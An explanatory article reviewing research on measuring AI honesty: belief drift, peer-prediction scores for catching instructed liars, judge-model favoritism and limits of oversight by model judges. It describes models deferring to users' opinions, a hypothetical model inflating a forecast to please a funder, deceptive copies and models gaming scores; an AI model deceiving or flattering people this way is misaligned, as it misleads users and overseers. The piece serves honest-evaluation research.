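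They then trained the smallest model on its own most rational answers. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the effect of another person's opinion rose from −0.042 to 0.657. As a result, the model's total shift toward a user's opinion fell by only about a third, and it now deferred to other people nearly as much as to the user.

### Holding an answer steady

Training can also reduce the drift that Falck and colleagues found. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer each multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all their earlier answers in view. The average probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. The models had received no new information, so the early shift violated the martingale property.

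Kim and colleagues found two ways to reduce it. One was to ask the question several times in separate conversations and put those answers at the start of the sequence. The other was to train the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. Both made the answers steadier, and using them together worked best.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on a common-sense test. The Brier scores add up the errors for all answer options, so they are higher than those for yes-or-no questions.

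| Method | Correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 78% | 0.345 |
| Ask repeatedly | 50% | 0.643 |
| Ask repeatedly, starting with five separate answers | 78% | 0.432 |
| The same, after training | 77% | 0.330 |

Repeated questioning alone made the model much less accurate, even though its probabilities eventually settled. Starting with separate answers restored the accuracy, but the Brier score was worse than with asking once. Training helped slightly. Kim and colleagues stress that less drift does not guarantee better calibration, and that their method stabilizes a belief whether or not it is true.

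He and colleagues suggest training models to lower their Martingale Scores and checking whether their Brier scores also improve. That check is essential because a model can reach a Martingale Score of zero by never changing its mind. On questions that never resolve, evaluators can't compute Brier scores to detect this.

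## 2024 to 2026: testing AI honesty by mutual prediction

A model can update its beliefs well and still misreport them. Suppose a research funder asks a model whether a project will succeed. The model's reasoning points to a 30 percent chance, but the funder clearly likes the project, so the model says 80 percent. If it adjusts its related answers to fit, it passes the consistency checks, and if it revises the 80 percent sensibly as news arrives, it also passes the martingale tests. The MASK benchmark catches the lie only if the model answers differently in a neutral setting, and comparing the model's statements with its choices helps only if it has choices to make.

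In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted peer prediction to language models, so that a model's answer scores well if it helps to predict what other models will answer. The idea is that honest answers all reflect the same truth, so an honest answer should predict the others better than a lie does.

### Who can predict whom

Qiu and colleagues opened their ICLR 2026 talk on the work with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. Someone who knows this can guess that other people will say 3, but someone who says 3 has no reason to expect others to say 4.

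This suggests a way to rank two people without knowing the correct answer. Alice and Bob each give their own answer and guess the other's. If Alice guesses Bob's answer and Bob fails to guess hers, Alice ranks higher. The "surprisingly popular" method relies on the same asymmetry.

The talk supports this ranking with the puzzle and a general argument, but doesn't report a test of it. The ranking can go wrong even when everyone is honest. Suppose Carl answers 5 by mistake, but he knows Alice is good at puzzles and guesses that she will say 4. Alice guesses that he will say 3. Carl then ranks above Alice.

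Qiu and colleagues were more worried about lying. If models earn rewards for predicting others and for being hard to predict, their best policy is to predict carefully and answer the question at random. So in the design the researchers tested, participants only answer the question, and a separate model makes the predictions.

### Source, target and expert

In each round, one participant is the source, whose answer earns the score. Another is the target, whose answer has to be predicted. The separate model that predicts it is the expert, although it may know much less than the participants. A round works as follows:

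1. Each participant writes an answer to the question.
2. The expert reads three earlier questions with the target's answers, and then the new question. The researchers calculate the probability it gives to the target's actual answer, one fragment of a word at a time.
3. They repeat the calculation, but now the expert also sees the source's answers to all four questions.
4. The source's score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

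Writing Aₛ for the source's answer and Aₜ for the target's, the score is

ln P(Aₜ given Aₛ) − ln P(Aₜ)

The researchers calculate these scores without using the correct answer, then add them up over all pairs of participants and all experts. If an expert gives the target's answer a probability of 20 percent before reading the source's answer and 60 percent after, the source earns ln 3, or 1.10. If a misleading answer from the source lowers the probability from 20 percent to 10 percent, the source loses ln 2, or 0.69.

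### What the theorem guarantees

In the incentive theorem, each participant has a private answer and can report either that answer or something else. The theorem assumes that the participants and experts agree on how likely every combination of private answers is. If so, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

The reason is that an honest source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which lying cannot raise. If σ is the rule that turns private answers into reports, and I stands for mutual information,

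I(σ(Aₛ); Aₜ) ≤ I(Aₛ; Aₜ)

As in earlier designs, participants could all reverse their answers without lowering their scores, provided the expert knew they were doing so. The theorem is also about reporting one's private answer, whether or not that answer is true, so a sincere mistake counts as honest.

Models trained on different data won't agree on those probabilities. Qiu and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, in which expectations differ but come from a common population. Nobody can then gain more than a small amount ε by lying, except with probability δ, if the participants and the experts each number at least

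16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + N/δ)

Here N is the number of possible answers, L₀ limits how far two models' expectations can differ, and I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another. For a question with four possible answers and both limits set at 0.5, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 1.6, the formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts to keep the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. Most of the experiments had a handful of participants and one expert, and the participants wrote free text, which has far more possible answers.

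Both theorems describe models that choose their answers to maximize the score, and neither rules out collusion. Most of the experiments scored models that had never trained on it, so whether the score works on them has to be tested.

### Size and correctness

Qiu and colleagues first checked whether better models score higher. The participants were Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the expert was Mistral 7B. The models answered 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine. The questions had known answers, which the researchers used only to check the results. Larger participants tended to score higher.

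The correlation between models' average scores in a domain and their accuracy there was 0.50 overall, 0.66 in science, technology and mathematics, and 0.33 elsewhere. It was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where the more accurate models tended to get lower scores.

Judging individual answers was a harder test. This time the participating models had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table shows how well two methods predicted whether an answer was correct. In the second, a model graded each answer from 1 to 10.

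| Size of the expert or grader | Mutual prediction, correlation with correctness | Direct grading, correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Mutual prediction worked best with small experts, and with the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations between scores and correctness partly to statistics, because a continuous score can't correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no outcome. But this effect can't make a correlation negative. If half the answers were right, scores with a bell-shaped distribution that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would still have a correlation of about 0.8 with correctness.

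### Instructed liars

The deception tests used copies of one model as participants. Some were told to answer informatively, and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the grader's size, direct grading did worse than chance at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Mutual prediction did better as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

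Qiu and colleagues explain this result by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out what the target will say without help, so the informant's honesty makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the informant, so a lie does more damage to the prediction and earns the liar a larger penalty.

However, the size gap between the expert and the participants doesn't reliably predict how often the honest copy scores higher. The honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the deceptive copy on 78.5 percent of questions with a 360-million-parameter expert, but on only 44.3 percent with a 3-billion-parameter expert. In the second case, more questions would only have made the wrong verdict look more certain. The highest figure, 80.6 percent, came from an expert almost five times the size of the participants.

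The score also depends on the other participants. With four participants and Mistral 7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant lied, but higher when two or three did. A smaller expert favored honest answers more consistently, although its results were mixed with three liars. An evaluator who suspects that most models share a motive to mislead, for instance about their own safety, can't assume that liars are a minority.

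The instructed lies were also false, so these tests can't show whether the score detects dishonesty or just error. One experiment used a more realistic case, a model that had learned to mislead people because its training rewarded human approval, and the trend with expert size was similar. But all the experiments used open models from 2024 or earlier, which are much weaker than the ones people now ask for advice.

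### Training away a lie

Qiu and colleagues also used the mutual-prediction score as a training signal. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The expert had only 135 million parameters.

This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from either the same small model or one with 7 billion parameters. The original model could already answer many of the questions, so the training mostly had to undo a habit of lying rather than teach new facts.

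The scored answers came from four copies of Llama, only one of which had instructions to deceive, so honest answers outnumbered deceptive ones. The researchers also prepared the pairs in advance, so the model could not generate new answers and learn which raised its score, as it would in a longer training process. The experiment is therefore only a limited test of whether a model could learn to game the score.

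### Reviews of research papers

An earlier design used a person's response as the target. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) scores models' reviews of research papers, a task with no correct answer. Its score, GEM, measures how much a model's review helps a language model predict a human's review of the same paper. The formula is the same as the source's score above, but another model first rewrites both reviews in a standard style so that similar phrasing doesn't raise the score. A second version gives the predictor the paper's abstract from the start, so a review gets credit only for what it adds to the abstract.

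For about 180 reviews of student projects, the scores' rank correlation with an instructor's grades was 0.30 without the rewriting, 0.43 with it, and 0.48 when the predictor also had the abstract. Asking GPT-4o to grade the reviews gave a higher correlation, 0.54.

However, GPT-4o was easier to fool than GEM. On reviews from the ICLR 2023 conference, it made two mistakes that GEM did not: it raised its grades when the researchers added the same empty sentences to every review, and it rated invented reviews based only on the paper's abstract above real ones.

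In a larger study two years later, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* that GEM could also give misleading scores. They used seven collections of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. In 37 tests, they removed or corrupted information, which should lower a score. In another 30, they changed the style or tone without adding information, which should not raise it.

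| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Failed to penalize lost information (of 37) | Rewarded empty changes (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading by GPT-5-mini | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Matching whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Matching single claims | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The third method comes from *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025). The method has a model judge whether two texts describe the same item, then subtracts the model's answer for an unrelated pair. Its perfect result in the last column means little by itself, because a score that hardly responds to anything will also stay the same after empty changes.

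The new method in the last row splits the reference text into separate claims and asks a model which of them the candidate text supports. It then subtracts the support for claims about an unrelated item, so vague remarks that fit any paper add nothing to the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the checking. The same model rewarded 20 of the 30 empty changes when it graded texts directly, so the improvement came from the method, not from a better model. But the researchers chose the changes in advance, and they point out that a model trained against the score might find others.

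All these designs need a reference that contains independent information. Xu and colleagues warned in 2024 that if every reviewer submitted a review written by GPT-4o, GEM might give GPT-4o the highest score.

### Errors in common

The same objection applies to any group of models trained on similar data. Mutual prediction rewards whatever their answers have in common, which may be a shared mistake.

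Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently, they agree on 82 percent of them (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91 percent, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence and whether they chose the same wrong answer.

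Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 models, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right on 71 percent of questions and a Llama model on 67 percent, although the two models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests was 41 and 51 percent.

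Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors. The comparison excluded pairs of models from the same developer, so a shared developer can't explain this result. The study does not establish that similarity causes the favoritism, and it measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

A small example shows why shared errors are so hard to detect. Two models judge whether arguments are sound. Half the arguments are sound, each judge approves half of them, and the judges agree 90 percent of the time. There are at least two possible explanations:

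| | Both judges are good | Both judges use the same shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| How they decide | Each is right 94.7% of the time, with independent errors | Each approves confident writing, with occasional independent slips |
| Both approve | 45% | 45% |
| Both reject | 45% | 45% |
| They disagree | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy of each judge | 94.7% | 50% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 99.7% | 50% |

In the second column, confident writing is unrelated to whether an argument is sound. The verdicts show the same pattern in both cases, so any score based only on the verdicts is also the same. More arguments would give a more precise estimate of the 90 percent but wouldn't help tell the two explanations apart. Goel and colleagues' measure would, because κ would be 0 for the good judges and 0.8 for the others, but an evaluator can't calculate it without knowing the judges' accuracy.

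The problem remains when one model predicts its own labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method of searching for labels that are logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. For instance, if "honesty is more harmless than lying" is true, "lying is more harmless than honesty" must be false. Labeling every such pair the wrong way round would also be logically consistent, so the choice depends on the model's existing idea of harmlessness. If that idea is mistaken, the labels can be consistent but false.

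### What averaging cannot fix

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, asked when an evaluator can rank models correctly using only scores from other models. If the only scores are pass and fail, one imperfect judge can be enough. Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of good answers and 40 percent of bad ones. A model with 70 percent good answers then has a 68 percent pass rate, and one with 50 percent good answers has a 60 percent pass rate. The better model ranks first, and the evaluator doesn't need to know the judge's error rates.

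This works only if the judge does better than chance and makes errors at the same rate for every model. The favoritism that Goel and colleagues found violates the second condition. If the judge passes 70 percent of the weaker model's bad answers because they resemble the judge's own, that model's pass rate rises to 75 percent and it ranks above the stronger model.

With three or more possible scores, even constant error rates are not enough. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and a judge scores every answer from 1 to 3.

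| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | True average if the judge is perfect | True average if it gives a 1 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Model Y | 40 | 12 | 48 | 2.08 | 2.12 |

Model Y is better if the judge is perfect, but model X is better if the judge is harsh on middling answers. Vossler and colleagues proved that such cases exist for any number of judges, so averaging more judges can't rule them out. Their proof uses only how often each judge gives each score. An evaluator can also look at which answers the judges agree on, but learning from this requires an assumption about how the judges' errors are related, as the example of the two judges shows.

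Rankings by models are often nearly right, but evaluators tend to be too sure of them. Evaluators usually calculate a margin of error by resampling the questions, which accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for uncertainty about the judges. Vossler and colleagues built a statistical model that accounts for both. The table shows how often a model's true rank fell inside its 95 percent interval.

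| Benchmark | Resampling the questions | Also allowing for doubt about the judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 56% | 89% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 37% | 74% |
| SummEval (summaries) | 73% | 92% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 100% | 100% |

The new intervals were more reliable because they were wider. The rankings hardly improved on GPQA and SummEval, and improved only modestly on the other three.

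### Outside evidence about the judges

One reply is to use models from different families. A third judge that assesses the arguments would agree with the two shortcut judges only half the time, so the evaluator would know that something was wrong, but not which judges to trust. Under mutual prediction, each shortcut judge would score about 0.37 for helping to predict the other, while the third judge, the only informative one, would score zero and rank last.

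Qiu and colleagues tested mixed families, with honest and deceptive versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma in equal numbers. Mutual prediction again did better with weaker experts, so its success doesn't depend on the honest answers coming from copies of one model or from a majority. But the deceptive models were following instructions to give wrong answers. The experiment did not test questions on which honest models from all three families share a false belief. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that coming from different developers is only weak evidence that models make different errors.

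Occasional checks by human experts address the problem more directly. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two explanations for the 90 percent agreement are equally likely. An expert then checks five randomly chosen verdicts on which the judges agree. Good judges would get all five right 98 percent of the time, while shortcut judges would do so 3 percent of the time. If all five are right, the probability that the judges are good rises from 50 to 97 percent.

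Spot checks require far less expert work than checking everything, but they rely on an expert who doesn't use the same shortcut. The theory behind them comes from work on peer grading, and none of the experiments above added them to a mutual-prediction score. Vossler and colleagues say their statistical model could use some correct scores, but they report only basic experiments comparing their correction with collecting such scores.

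The third reply is to validate the method on questions with known answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on such questions and keeping the one that works best. This reply has the most evidence of the three, since their main experiments all used questions with known answers. Those experiments also show that a score validated in one subject can fail in another. The score's correlation with accuracy was 0.82 in biology but only 0.02 in the humanities. Judging the merit of an argument is probably more like the humanities than like biology.
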